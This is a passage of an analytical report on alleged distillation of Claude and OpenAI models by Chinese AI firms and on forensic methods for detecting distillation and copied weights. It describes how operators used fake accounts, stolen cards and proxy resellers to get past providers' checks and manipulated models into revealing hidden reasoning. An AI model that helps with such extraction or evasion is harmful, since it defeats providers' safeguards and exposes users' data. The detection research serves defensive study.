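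Awareness is also a weak charge, because a government can know about a practice without ordering it, paying for it or receiving the results. Beijing certainly knew of the allegations by the time of the advisory, because Anthropic had published some in February and American officials had raised the subject in Chengdu in July. The agencies presumably mean that officials knew what the companies were doing while they did it, but they do not say which officials or when. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* also interprets the advisory's wording as an allegation of awareness, not direction, and calls it notably cautious compared with the technical detail.

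CyberScoop describes the practice as "tacitly encouraged but not directed" by political leaders. This is a stronger claim than saying leaders were aware of it, and some public evidence supports a version of it. A Reuters investigation published by AsiaOne found that Chinese government documents promote distillation as a way to spread AI through the economy. In January 2026, eight agencies issued a policy package for manufacturing that supports distillation. The documents contain no instruction to distil American models, and a Chinese factory could follow the policy by distilling an open Chinese model without breaking anyone's terms.

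### Anthropic's September report

Two days after the advisory, Anthropic published far larger numbers in its *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026), which accuses seven Chinese companies and gives counts for five. The counts cover different lengths of time, so the daily averages in the table are more comparable than the totals.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
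|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | about 1.6 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | over 23 million | about 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | about 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.AI) | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | about 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | about 20,000 |

The Alibaba figure covers some of the same period as the 28.8 million exchanges in the June letter, so the two should not be added together. The Reuters story carried by WDEZ attributes the 151 million figure to Anthropic, and other coverage must do the same because no one else has made a count.

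At its peak, the Alibaba campaign produced nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts. On average, each account sent a request about every 100 seconds around the clock, which suggests automation. Automated use is common, though, since a coding agent can send hundreds of requests while working on one task. Anthropic's case rests more on the content of the requests, which it says made Claude write out its reasoning in a fixed format. It also says Alibaba converted the results into training data for Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7.

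A provider normally cannot prove from its logs that particular models were trained on the data. Anthropic may have had better evidence, because it says some of the accused companies also used Claude for programming. SenseTime allegedly had Claude write its distillation software and start and monitor training runs. Alibaba allegedly used Claude to develop the systems on which it builds models, and Zhipu allegedly used it to clean the reasoning traces it had collected and score training data. When a customer asks a model on Anthropic's servers to debug a training program, parts of that program appear in Anthropic's logs. Such logs could show the training itself, which is step 4 of the chain, but Anthropic has not published them.

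#### Customers who thought they were using Kimi

Anthropic also alleges that Moonshot silently forwarded its own customers' requests to Claude and presented Claude's answers to them as Kimi's. Anthropic counted almost 300,000 such requests in one ten-day period, through 5,380 accounts that mostly appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. DeepSeek allegedly did the same with selected users of coding tools. Xiaomi allegedly saved its customers' sessions and replayed them to Claude later, without using the answers to serve those customers.

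According to Anthropic, the forwarded material included live passwords for a Russian government database and surveillance footage that a user, probably affiliated with the Chinese military, wanted Kimi to analyse. If this is true, the companies exposed their customers' secrets to an American competitor, whose staff examined them while investigating.

These cases make the exchange counts harder to interpret, because an exchange in Anthropic's tally is not always a training example. Anthropic says Moonshot kept "at least a portion" of the forwarded exchanges for training. The rest may only have served customers, which would appeal to a company short of chips. An intermediary between the customer and Moonshot, rather than Moonshot itself, could also have swapped the models, though it would have little reason to replace a cheap model with an expensive one unless it was paying with somebody else's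 account. Anthropic describes how DeepSeek's systems sorted users before forwarding their requests, but not how it learned this.

#### Proxy resellers

Most of the traffic allegedly came through proxy resellers, which their users call transfer stations. According to Anthropic, these services open thousands of accounts under false identities, pay with fake or stolen cards and sometimes use API keys stolen from legitimate companies. Their customers include people who only want to use Claude in a country where Anthropic doesn't sell it. In February, Anthropic described one network that ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with unrelated customers' requests.

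In its September report, Anthropic says that some accounts in a pool it had linked to Alibaba also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. This mixing makes an account weaker evidence of which company is behind a request. If one pool serves several companies, finding a DeepSeek researcher among its users doesn't show that all of the pool's traffic came from DeepSeek. Anthropic has to sort the requests one by one, using their content and metadata, and its published counts don't include an error rate for that sorting.

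Resellers also keep copies of what passes through them. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access*, an article on the website of the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes how proxy server operators collect users' requests and sell the logs as training data. Anthropic says SenseTime bought transcripts of this kind. A company that buys them can train on Claude's answers without sending Claude a request. Anthropic's logs would then show only the original users, who may not know that their transcripts were sold.

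MiniMax allegedly set up its own reseller through a shell company. The service offers only models from Anthropic and OpenAI, not even MiniMax's own, and Anthropic concludes that MiniMax built it to harvest exchanges. But Chinese customers can easily get Chinese models without a reseller, so a business that just wanted to make money from restricted American models might offer the same selection. The inference about Xiaomi is also weak. Anthropic writes that Xiaomi "may have" offered a free trial of a model to collect conversations for distillation. It bases this on timing, since most of the traffic to Claude began as the trial was ending, but companies often offer free trials to win users.

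### OpenAI's case against Moonshot

On 30 September OpenAI published *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, an account of a campaign it first observed in early July. OpenAI says the operators manipulated its models into reproducing hidden reasoning, but did not break its encryption, compromise a database or get direct access to stored conversations. It calls the activity "consistent with adversarial distillation", meaning that distillation would explain the activity, but does not claim to have seen any training.

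OpenAI linked a core cluster of the activity to people associated with Moonshot. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals 'novel' encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, reports that OpenAI offered no hard evidence for the link. Anthropic's report three weeks earlier gives the accusation some weight, because Anthropic had separate logs and alleged similar conduct, saying that Moonshot sought Claude's hidden reasoning in the same months. But OpenAI had read Anthropic's accusations by the time it published its own, and investigators who already suspect a company can more easily find signs of its involvement.

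By November OpenAI was closing thousands or even tens of thousands of accounts in some weeks, according to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026). The outlet warns readers that when OpenAI catches one account, it closes the whole network of linked accounts at once. If OpenAI links accounts by mistake, innocent customers can lose access, especially those who bought it from a reseller without knowing who else was using it.

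### Evidence that does not depend on the accusers' logs

Chinese researchers have published a good deal about their use of American models. Reuters reviewed more than 300 papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents for its November investigation. In an April 2025 paper, Alibaba researchers described using two OpenAI models, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, to write non-Chinese training examples. They refined and scored the answers, then trained small Qwen models on them. In February 2026, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the delivery company Meituan described training a small model on GPT-4o's plans for coordinating groups of AI agents. Reuters also found companies that sell software for automating the process. A former Alibaba engineer, speaking anonymously, told Reuters that the attraction was getting repeated use out of one expensive query.

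Jamestown's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* reviews dozens of Chinese papers from 2024 to 2026. Some describe efforts to acquire the reasoning abilities of Western models and to develop ways to hide signs of copying. Some of the researchers have ties to the Chinese military and defence industry.

The papers are better evidence than anything the accusers have released for the general claim that Chinese developers train on American models' answers, because the people who did the work wrote the papers. They are much weaker evidence for the specific accusations. A 2025 paper about GPT-4o doesn't confirm that Alibaba ran thousands of fake Claude accounts in 2026, and people who use fake accounts are unlikely to disclose it in a paper.

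### The replies from China

China's Ministry of Commerce responded to the advisory on 9 September. Its spokesperson called the allegations groundless and without legal basis, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in Global Times, a newspaper owned by the Chinese Communist Party. The spokesperson said distillation is a neutral technique that developers around the world use, including American ones, and that calling it an attack shows American anxiety and a double standard. The ministry accused Washington of seeking a monopoly on computing power and promised "resolute countermeasures" if the United States used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies.

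The Chinese embassy in Washington rejected the earlier accusations and said that Beijing "attaches great importance to the protection of intellectual property rights". After the advisory, embassy spokesman Liu Chang dismissed the claims as a deliberate attack on China's AI development, The Next Web reported, citing Bloomberg.

These replies mostly defend distillation in general, which the American agencies also accept as legitimate. Chen and Li's article includes no response from the ministry to the claims about false identities, stolen payment cards or forwarded customer requests. The ministry does object that the advisory provided no evidence. Judging by what is public, that objection is largely fair, because the agencies published their conclusions without the supporting records.

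Chinese officials seem to have been a little more flexible in private, at the Chengdu talks, about acting against intellectual-property theft. The only source for this is an American official who spoke to Reuters. Neither the US Commerce Department nor China's Cyberspace Administration responded to questions from Reuters.

The ministry also said in July that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. Global Times repeats this without naming any of the companies. The claim may well be true, because several Chinese developers publish their weights. But the Americans complain about fake accounts and broken terms, and an American company needs neither to distil a Chinese model whose licence allows it, so the claim doesn't answer that complaint. It is a better answer to officials who talk as if distillation itself were wrong.

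The accused companies have said almost nothing. None of the three that Anthropic named in February had responded publicly when TechInformed covered the post. None of the six in the advisory replied to requests for comment, The Next Web reports. Alibaba did not answer Global Times in June or Reuters in November. Their silence is weak evidence of guilt, since a company facing possible sanctions has good reason to let its government respond. But the companies have not rebutted the specific claims, and an innocent company could have demanded to see the logs.

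Others have defended the Chinese developers. Tian Feng, a former dean of SenseTime's research institute on the AI industry, told Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, that Anthropic was trying to "kick away the ladder" behind it. Less than three months later, Anthropic accused SenseTime too. Liu Wei, who directs a laboratory at Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, said that Washington was linking companies' ordinary technical work to the Chinese state and military to justify sanctions. But Chinese commentary varies, and 新智元's article on OpenAI's bans calls distillation a grey-area practice that everyone tacitly knows about.

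### What the accusers stand to gain

The American companies compete with the developers they accuse. Global Times cites figures from OpenRouter, a service that directs customers' requests to many models. In those figures, Chinese models had higher weekly usage than American ones for 19 weeks in a row up to early September. An American company losing customers to cheaper models benefits if people believe those models are copies.

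OpenAI and Anthropic also want the government to act. OpenAI addressed its February memo to a congressional committee, and Anthropic sent its Alibaba letter to two senators before a hearing on AI. In its February post, Anthropic argued that distillation strengthens the case for restricting chip exports to China, a policy it had long supported. It wrote that people who didn't know about the distillation would wrongly take the rapid progress of Chinese companies as proof that the restrictions do not work. In its November post, OpenAI called on Congress to pass legislation and strengthen export controls, according to 新智元.

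Critics also say that the accusers built their own models on other people's work. CyberScoop notes that leading AI companies face lawsuits from artists, authors and media organisations over training data, and Fortune (2026) mentioned Anthropic's February accusation alongside its $1.5 billion copyright settlement. The charge of hypocrisy is reasonable, but it doesn't affect whether Moonshot or Alibaba used fake accounts.

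The companies' interests are a reason to question how they presented their findings, including which campaigns they disclosed and whether they counted every exchange or only those that plausibly fed training. They are a weaker reason to think the companies invented the campaigns. Anthropic had to admit that tens of thousands of fraudulent accounts had got past its checks, which is embarrassing for a company that markets itself on safety, and it named large companies that could sue. It could resolve much of the remaining doubt by letting an independent auditor examine a sample of the logs confidentially. Neither its February post nor its September account of distillation mentions such an audit.

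## Can a model's answers show which model it learned from?

The accusers' logs are private, but anyone can question a model once its developer has released it. If training on Claude's answers leaves a recognisable pattern in another model's answers, outsiders can look for that pattern without Anthropic's help. In experiments, the best tests can usually identify which model on a short list the answers came from. They are much less dependable in the current disputes, because the suspected model may have been trained on answers from many models and the American companies hide the text that is most useful for the tests.

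### Models that call themselves Claude

Users have reported that two Chinese models, Z.AI's GLM 5.2 and Moonshot's Kimi K3, introduced themselves as Claude. *Does distilling Claude carry the persona with it*, by Berczi and Kim of the MATS training programme, investigated whether the models had picked up more than the name. The Russian journalist Antipov (2026) gives their figures in *Секретный промпт превращает китайский ИИ в честного американского диссидента*. Without special instructions, GLM used its own name in all ten trials, while Kimi called itself Kimi six times and Claude four times. Kimi stopped mentioning Claude after 20 July, perhaps because Moonshot had changed a setting on its servers.

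Berczi and Kim then told the models that they were Claude. GLM's share of uncensored answers to sensitive questions about China rose from 17% to 85%. It also lied less often for a promised reward, though other assigned identities had a similar effect. Kimi's behaviour hardly changed. So GLM seems to have a separate Claude-like character, although it never volunteered the name in the trials, and Kimi, which did volunteer it, seems to have none. Kimi may still have learned from Claude, because a model that already behaved like Claude would change little when told it was Claude. Either result could come from distillation or from stray Claude conversations in the training data.

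Models often claim to come from a company that did not make them. *Just Ask* (2026) reports this for 11 of 41 models. Five named OpenAI, four named Anthropic and four named DeepSeek, with some naming more than one. The four that named Anthropic came from China's ByteDance, France's Mistral and two American developers, AllenAI and Prime Intellect. *STEMMA* (2026) also found that models which misidentify themselves mostly claim to be from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. Web pages often mention these companies, and *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (2024) had already linked some kinds of identity confusion to general training data that refers to popular services.

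Some of the 11 may still have learned the name from the company's own model. For instance, *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) notes that AllenAI trained its OLMo 2 model on answers from OpenAI's GPT-4o. A wrong name is therefore some evidence that a model was trained on another model's text, but poor evidence that its developer ran a campaign to collect that text.

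When a suspect model's answer identifies it as Claude, Claude may in fact have written the answer, because the developer may have forwarded the request to Claude, as Anthropic alleges Moonshot and DeepSeek did. An investigator can rule this out by downloading the suspect model's weights, if they are public, and running the model locally.

Shared phrases are also weak evidence. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (Rawat, Chen and colleagues, 2026) counted stock phrases in 200 mathematics answers from each of three models. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B used numbered "Step" headings in all 200, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote "Let's solve this step by step" in 66, and Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview wrote "I've got this problem" in 35. A student model can copy such phrases from its teacher model, but people also write them, and a developer can instruct the teacher to leave them out.

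Some commentators look at benchmark scores instead. *GLM-5.2 is the new best open model*, a post on LessWrong, says Z.AI very likely distilled GLM-5.2 heavily from Claude Opus, and argues that distilled models do better on benchmarks than on unusual tasks. GLM-5.2's results fit this pattern, but a developer that trained its model on tasks resembling the benchmarks would get the same pattern without distilling from another model.

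### Why unrelated models can sound alike

A developer that collects web pages today also collects answers from ChatGPT and Claude that people have pasted into them. Its model can learn the chatbots' phrasing and sometimes their names, even if nobody at the company has ever prompted either one.

Public datasets have a stronger effect because they consist of a teacher's answers in a form ready for training. The research model s1.1-32B, for example, was trained on a dataset generated with DeepSeek-R1. Anyone can download such a dataset and train a student of R1 on it. A test that detects R1's influence on that student would be right, even though the student's developer had no dealings with DeepSeek.

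Models can also give similar answers because they were built from the same published weights. Many developers start from Alibaba's Qwen models, for example, and their products may share response patterns that come from Qwen.

Similar training can also produce similar writing. If two companies reward their models for correct answers to mathematics problems, both models may learn to stop and check their work. Jang and colleagues list the typical patterns of 19 models, including "Hmmm" for DeepSeek-R1, "Wait a minute" for QwQ-32B-Preview and "Hmm, let me" for Qwen3-8B. These phrases could come from one model copying another, or from separate training runs that rewarded checking.

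Even so, model families have distinct styles. *Who's Behind the Text?* (Ko, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents ATLAS, a program trained to assign a text to one of five families: GPT, Claude, Gemini, Mistral or Llama. ATLAS has a separate language model adapted to each family's writing, and it picks the family whose model best predicts the text. It was right 99.7% of the time on kinds of text and model versions included in its training, and 74% of the time when both the subject matter and the model version were new, compared with 20% for random guessing.

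ATLAS also identified the known teacher of every distilled model that Ko and colleagues tested. However, it measures resemblance, which any of the causes above could produce in a commercial model with an undisclosed history.

### Comparing a model with its earlier self

Rawat and colleagues designed a method called DistillDetect to separate what a model learned recently from what it knew before. Besides the suspect, it requires a reference model, which is an earlier or related version of the suspect that ideally never saw the candidate teachers' answers. The method works as follows:

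1. The investigator gives each candidate teacher the same questions, about 200 of them, and stores the answers.
2. A program feeds each answer to the suspect and calculates the loss, which is the same error as in training, −ln p, averaged over the answer's tokens. Text that the model finds easy to predict has a low loss.
3. The program does the same with the reference model.
4. It subtracts one loss from the other to get the candidate's score, and averages the scores over all the questions.

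In symbols, for an answer y from a candidate teacher,

score(y) = −(ℓ_suspect(y) − ℓ_reference(y)),

where ℓ is the loss. A high score means that the suspect predicts this teacher's text much better than its earlier version did. The table shows a case with invented losses.

| Candidate teacher | Suspect's loss | Reference model's loss | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.10 | 1.40 | 0.30 |
| B | 1.20 | 1.35 | 0.15 |
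| C | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.02 |

DistillDetect chooses A because the suspect improved most over the reference model on A's text. A test that used only the suspect's own loss (the raw likelihood) would choose C, because the suspect predicts C's text best. But the reference model predicts that text almost as well, so C probably just writes predictable text.

One candidate always comes first, even when none of them taught the suspect. DistillDetect therefore looks at the margin between the top two candidates, here 0.30 − 0.15 = 0.15, and compares it with a threshold set on models whose history is known. Rawat and colleagues got a threshold of 0.067 from their controlled experiments. To check that the lead isn't an accident of the chosen questions, the program calculates

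t = (margin − threshold) / (s / √N),

where N is the number of questions and s measures how much A's lead over B varies between them. With 200 questions and an invented s of 0.4, t is about 2.9. If the true margin were no larger than the threshold, a result this high would turn up about 0.2% of the time. The program doubles this to 0.4%, because it chose A after seeing the scores and A had two rivals. Rawat and colleagues count a suspect as distilled only if the corrected figure is below 5% on two separate sets of questions and both sets point to the same teacher.

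The 0.4% is not the probability that the suspect is innocent. A model that learned from a public dataset of A's answers would pass the same test, and so might a student of another teacher that resembles A but is missing from the list.

### How well DistillDetect works

Rawat and colleagues trained the students themselves so that they would know which model had taught each one. They combined four small models from Meta, Google and Alibaba with three teachers and two sets of mathematics and reasoning questions, which made 24 students. They kept the 19 whose mathematics test results improved with the training. A fourth candidate teacher, Google's Gemma 3 27B, had taught none of the students, so guessing would be right 25% of the time.

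| True teacher | Students | Identified by raw likelihood | Identified by DistillDetect | Passed the full test | False positives with an unfamiliar teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 6 | 0% | 100% | 6 | 4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6 | 0% | 100% | 6 | 1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7 | 28.6% | 100% | 1 | 0 |

DistillDetect made no mistakes in the identification columns, which assume that the true teacher is on the list. The full test is harder because it has to decide whether any candidate was the teacher. In that test, DistillDetect missed six of the seven students of Llama, which doesn't write out long reasoning and left a fainter signal.

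For the last column, Rawat and colleagues took the true teacher off the list and set the threshold without using any of its students. The test then named a wrong teacher for 5 of the 19 students. When they also used other students of that teacher to set the threshold, the test named no wrong teachers. An investigator who suspects that a model learned from Claude would therefore want a threshold based on several known students of Claude.

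Rawat and colleagues also tested DistillDetect on seven models that other people had trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers. It ranked R1 first among ten candidates for all seven, and six passed the full test when the threshold for each was set using the other six. When the threshold came from the laboratory students instead, the method was right in only 15 of 28 cases, about as good as chance. When they gave it R1's final answers without the reasoning traces, it identified the teacher for none of the seven.

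The choice of reference model can matter as much. When GPT-OSS-120B was the teacher and the student was built on the instruction-trained version of Llama 3.2 3B, accuracy was 100% with the instruction-trained version as the reference and 0% with the base model.

In one experiment, DistillDetect identified the right teacher after the student had trained on just 32 examples. Because the method is this sensitive, a positive result doesn't show whether the teacher contributed much of the student's ability.

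### Three disputed models

Rawat and colleagues also tried the method on three models whose developers have not disclosed all the training data. They call the results preliminary and don't draw definite conclusions.

The clearest result is for Alibaba's QwQ-32B, whose preview version from November 2024 makes a good reference model. DeepSeek-R1 ranked first among the possible teachers by a wide margin on both sets of questions. The dates also fit, since DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 and Alibaba released the finished QwQ-32B in March. Alibaba may well have trained QwQ on R1's answers.

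For DeepSeek-R1, OpenAI's o1 and QwQ-32B-Preview ranked near the top. Rawat and colleagues added a second test, based on o1's unusually frequent use of special characters such as typographic bullets. They prepared two versions of o1's answers, one with these characters and one with plain codes in their place, and measured how much more the codes raised the suspect model's loss than the reference model's. The difference was between 0.057 and 0.073 for four student models they had trained on o1's answers, at most 0.037 for models that had presumably never learned from o1, and 0.937 for R1.

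R1's gap was 13 times as large as that of models known to have learned from o1, so distillation may not explain all of it. The reference model was DeepSeek-MoE-16B, which is older and far smaller than R1, so the gap may also reflect many of the other changes DeepSeek made between the two. The choice of reference model can greatly affect the result. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the gap was 0.32 with one reference model and 0.83 with another. The R1 result is consistent with OpenAI's accusation that DeepSeek distilled its models, but it is only weak support.

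Bob Rotsted, one of the paper's six authors, works at OpenAI, which also contributed gifts to the research. OpenAI had already accused DeepSeek, so it had an interest in this result. The code is public, so others can repeat the test with a better reference model if they can find one.

The method can mislead, as in the case of GPT-OSS. OpenAI has published no suitable earlier version of the model, so Rawat and colleagues used GPT-2 XL, which is much older and simpler. GPT-OSS, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B-Preview may all have learned from OpenAI's o1, so the results don't establish that OpenAI distilled a Chinese model, even though R1 and QwQ came out before GPT-OSS. Rawat and colleagues call their conclusion about GPT-OSS highly uncertain.

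### Working from current answers alone

An outsider often has no copy of the suspect model from before the alleged distillation. Jang and colleagues built SCOUT, a method that compares only the current answers of the suspect model and the models it may have learned from.

SCOUT replaces every word in a model's answers with its part of speech and counts sequences of three to five parts of speech. For example, "let me start" and "let me think" both become verb, pronoun, verb, a sequence that Qwen3-8B uses far more often than most models do. SCOUT builds a profile of each candidate teacher model by averaging the counts over about 200 of its answers. It then drops the 15% of sequences that vary least between candidates and measures how far the suspected student's answers are from each profile.

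These distances need a correction, because some candidates write in such an ordinary way that every model is close to them. SCOUT compares the suspect's distance with those of the other candidates:

Z = (D − μ) / σ,

where D is the suspect's average distance from a candidate's profile, μ is the other candidates' average distance from the same profile, and σ is the spread of their distances. Suppose the suspect is 0.40 from A and 0.38 from B, so that B looks closer. If the other candidates average 0.55 from A with a spread of 0.10, A's Z is −1.5. If they average 0.42 from B with a spread of 0.08, B's Z is only −0.5. The suspect is unusually close to A, and SCOUT chooses it. When the two lowest values of Z are too similar, the program abstains.

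Jang and colleagues tested SCOUT on 12 public models that various groups had made by further training two students of DeepSeek-R1, mostly with reinforcement learning. SCOUT traced all 12 to R1 on each of four sets of questions, two about mathematics and two made up of ordinary conversation. DistillDetect also traced all 12 on the mathematics questions when its reference model came from before the distillation. With a reference model that had already learned from R1, it traced only 3, because the comparison then measured the later training. On the conversation questions, even with the earlier reference model, it traced none of the 12 on one set and 4 on the other.

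In a separate experiment with 19 students trained on mathematics, SCOUT detected the teacher of 18. With 19 students trained on conversation, it detected the teacher of 15. It produced no false positives in either group when the true teacher was missing. These results are better than DistillDetect's, though they come from SCOUT's own inventors.

SCOUT is much less reliable when the list of candidates includes other models that learned from the same source as the suspect. Jang and colleagues tested seven students of R1, each time adding the other six to the list. SCOUT had named R1 for all seven with the original list, but with the longer list it named R1 for only one. DistillDetect still named R1 for six when it had a proper reference model, an old version of the suspect. Such a model is therefore very useful when several candidates learned from the same source.

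### Marks planted in advance

A provider can also prepare for a later dispute by putting a hidden pattern into its model's answers. *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (Xu, Robey and colleagues, 2026) builds on an existing watermark. Before each token, a secret key and the previous two tokens determine a random half of the vocabulary, called the green list, and the provider's program makes the tokens on it slightly more likely. Readers can't see the green lists, but a student model trained on enough of this text also becomes more likely to produce green tokens.

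Xu and colleagues developed a better way to choose which green tokens to favour. The provider runs a small model as a stand-in for the unknown student and favours the green tokens to which the stand-in already assigns a high probability, because a student learns these most easily. In one comparison on school mathematics problems, the new method lowered the p-value from 0.09 to 0.01, with the teacher's answers equally accurate under both methods.

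A p-value here is the probability that a model with no connection to the key would show at least this much preference for green tokens. Such a model should choose green half the time. If the suspect does so at a rate g over n tokens, each in a different context, the p-value is at most

exp(−2n(g − 0.5)²).

With g = 0.52 and 5,000 tokens, that is about 1.8%. With 20,000 tokens, it is about one in nine million. The test also works on a closed model, because the provider can count tokens in the model's answers, but it needs more tokens than it would with access to the model's probabilities.

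Traces of a provider's watermark in another model are a firmer basis for an accusation than resemblance. The key is random and secret, so a model won't prefer the right tokens just because it shares an ancestor with the provider's model or was trained in a similar way. It could still pick up that preference from a public dataset that contains marked answers. The provider would also have to prove that it chose the key beforehand, for instance by depositing it with a third party, because someone who tries enough keys will eventually find one that fits by chance.

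The method can't help with answers that a rival collected before the marking began. Stronger marks also make the teacher's answers worse, so Xu and colleagues expect providers to mark only their answers to suspicious-looking requests. A student would then train on a mix of marked and unmarked answers, and in their experiments the signal faded as the marked share fell. They tested students with about three billion weights, immediately after training. Rawat and colleagues cite other research in which further training often weakened or removed watermarks.

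### Tracing single sentences

*Where Did This Sentence Come From?* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2025) examines which parts of a student model's answer come from its teacher. The researchers, some of whom work at Alibaba Cloud, had a distilled student answer a question, then calculated how probable each sentence of the answer was for that model, for its teacher and for the student before distillation.

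If the teacher gives a sentence a probability of 0.6 per token and the original student gives it 0.1, Liu and colleagues attribute the sentence to the teacher. If both give it 0.3 and the distilled model gives it 0.7, distillation has strengthened a habit the student already had. The remaining sentences either fit the original student better or are about equally likely for all three models. In the models they examined, the first two kinds of sentence together made up more than 70% of the output on average. Sentences from the teacher were most common near the beginning of the output, where a model analyses the question and plans its answer.

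The method helps to explain what distillation does, but it can't identify the teacher model, because the investigator has to supply a candidate. Liu and colleagues repeated the analysis with different teachers for LIMO-v2, which had several. They also needed the probabilities from the teacher and from both versions of the student. In a dispute about Claude, only Anthropic could supply the teacher's probabilities.

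### Conditions in a real dispute

DistillDetect might not be able to confirm the allegation that Moonshot used Claude Fable 5 to improve Kimi K3, because it assumes that at most one of the candidate models was a teacher. The US agencies' advisory lists 18 alleged teachers, including Fable 5. If Kimi learned about equally from Claude and GPT models, both could score highly, but the margin between them would be small and the test would not identify either as a teacher. SCOUT might abstain for the same reason. Jang and colleagues found traces of both GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in Dream-7B, which had learned from both, but they knew from its documentation which teachers to look for.

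A developer may also have a second model rewrite the first model's answers before training on them, as the Shanghai researchers did with o1's. Rawat and colleagues don't know whether their method would identify the model that wrote the original answer, the model that rewrote it, a mixture of the two or neither.

Choosing which candidate teachers to test is also difficult. An investigator can leave out the true teacher by mistake or because its provider has withdrawn it. But including every plausible version of Claude adds the closely related models on which SCOUT failed.

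Hidden reasoning is probably the largest obstacle, since DistillDetect failed completely without R1's reasoning traces. Anthropic has Claude's traces, so it could run the test on any Chinese model with public weights. But outsiders could check the result only if Anthropic released the traces or let an auditor see them, and it accuses its rivals of trying to get those traces.

A clean reference model may not exist either. If Alibaba trained several Qwen versions in a row on Claude's answers, as Anthropic alleges, comparing version 3.7 with 3.6 would hide whatever both had learned from Claude, much as in the test where DistillDetect got 3 of 12 right. An investigator would have to compare 3.7 with an earlier version instead, and that comparison would also pick up every other change made since.

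A teacher's pattern seems to remain detectable after later reinforcement learning. Jang and colleagues followed 13 public models through their training and could still measure the pattern at every later stage, including after reinforcement learning. These were research models with up to 32 billion weights, and a leading company may train for much longer. Further training on a different teacher's answers had a much larger effect. When Jang and colleagues gave 18 students a second teacher, SCOUT identified that teacher for all 18 by the end. When the second teacher was removed from the list of candidates, SCOUT identified the first for only 6 of the 18, no better than guessing.

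There is also a mathematical limit. Imagine that an investigator has to decide between two equally likely training histories by looking only at a model's current answers. Jang and colleagues show that the chance of being right is at most

(1 + TV) / 2,

where TV measures how much the two histories change the distribution of answers, from 0 for no difference to 1 for no overlap. If TV is 0.2, even a perfect method is right at most 60% of the time.

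### What a result can establish

A positive result from a well-calibrated test is good evidence that the suspected model learned from text by the named teacher or a close relative of it. How strong that evidence is depends on the test's false-positive rate, which researchers have measured only on small groups of models. SCOUT produced no false positives among 19 mathematics student models, but that result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 15%, even if the 19 count as independent cases. Such a rate would be too high for a verdict based on the test alone, though a positive result would be a good reason to ask the developer for its training records.

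A positive result is more convincing when other evidence agrees with it. Providers can misidentify a customer from account and traffic records, and a test of answers can attribute a similarity to the wrong source. Because these are different mistakes, agreement between the records and the test would be hard to dismiss as error. Timing could also help if the teacher's pattern first appears in the version of a model that the developer trained after the alleged campaign.

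A negative result is usually much weaker evidence. Jang and colleagues write that "non-detection does not establish non-use", and DistillDetect missed six of seven known students of Llama. A negative result would be useful evidence if the investigator had the teacher's full reasoning traces, a clean reference model and a suspect model with one recent teacher. DistillDetect detected all 12 of its laboratory students of GPT-OSS and Qwen3 under those conditions, but the current disputes don't meet them.

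Neither result shows how the developer got the text. Alibaba could have run R1 on its own machines, because DeepSeek publishes the weights. Claude's answers could have come from fake accounts, transcripts sold by a reseller, a public dataset or customers' own files. The same text has the same effect on the student model whichever way the developer got it, so the student's answers can't show where the text came from or who paid for the account.

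## Can copied weights be recognised?

An examiner who has both models' files can usually tell whether one model's weights came from the other, even after extensive further training. This is easier than detecting distillation because models trained from scratch start with different random weights, and training doesn't make them match, even when the architecture and data are the same. A developer who starts from someone else's weights usually changes them only a little. *modelDNA* (2026), which describes a program for tracing models' ancestry, cites earlier research showing that fine-tuning and reinforcement learning barely change the direction of a base model's weights, meaning their proportions to one another.

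The same paper says this kind of test can't detect distillation, because a student model has its own weights. Comparing files can only show whether a developer started from another model's file, so it can't confirm or refute the allegation that Moonshot trained Kimi on Claude's answers.

### A test of independence

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, Stanford, 2025) presents a test whose null hypothesis (the assumption it tries to disprove) is that two models started from separately drawn random weights. A model distilled from another therefore counts as independent of it if it started from its own random weights.

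Each layer of a language model contains thousands of small computing units, called hidden units, and their order doesn't matter. If someone swaps unit 5 with unit 900 and moves their connections too, the model gives the same answers. In two independent models, then, unit 5 of one has no reason to resemble unit 5 of the other more than it resembles unit 900. If one model descends from the other, unit 5 usually still matches unit 5. The test works as follows:

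1. For each layer, a program pairs every hidden unit in model A with a unit in model B so that the paired units have weights as similar as possible.
2. It measures how closely the pairs follow the original order, using a rank correlation:

   r = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / (h(h² − 1)),

   where h is the number of units and dᵢ is the distance between unit i's position and its partner's.
3. It converts r into a p-value and combines the p-values of all the layers.

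Suppose a layer has only five units, and units 1 to 5 of A pair with units 1, 2, 3, 5 and 4 of B. The squared distances add up to 2, so r is 0.9. Five units have 120 possible orders, and only five are at least this close to A's order. The p-value is the chance that independent models would match at least this well, which is 5 in 120, or about 4%. With thousands of units in each of 32 layers, the p-values for related models fell below 10⁻³⁰⁷, too small for the software to represent accurately.

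A p-value that small rules out coincidence, but it doesn't show which model came first. Two models that descend from a common ancestor also produce a tiny p-value, and Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their test can't distinguish this case from direct copying.

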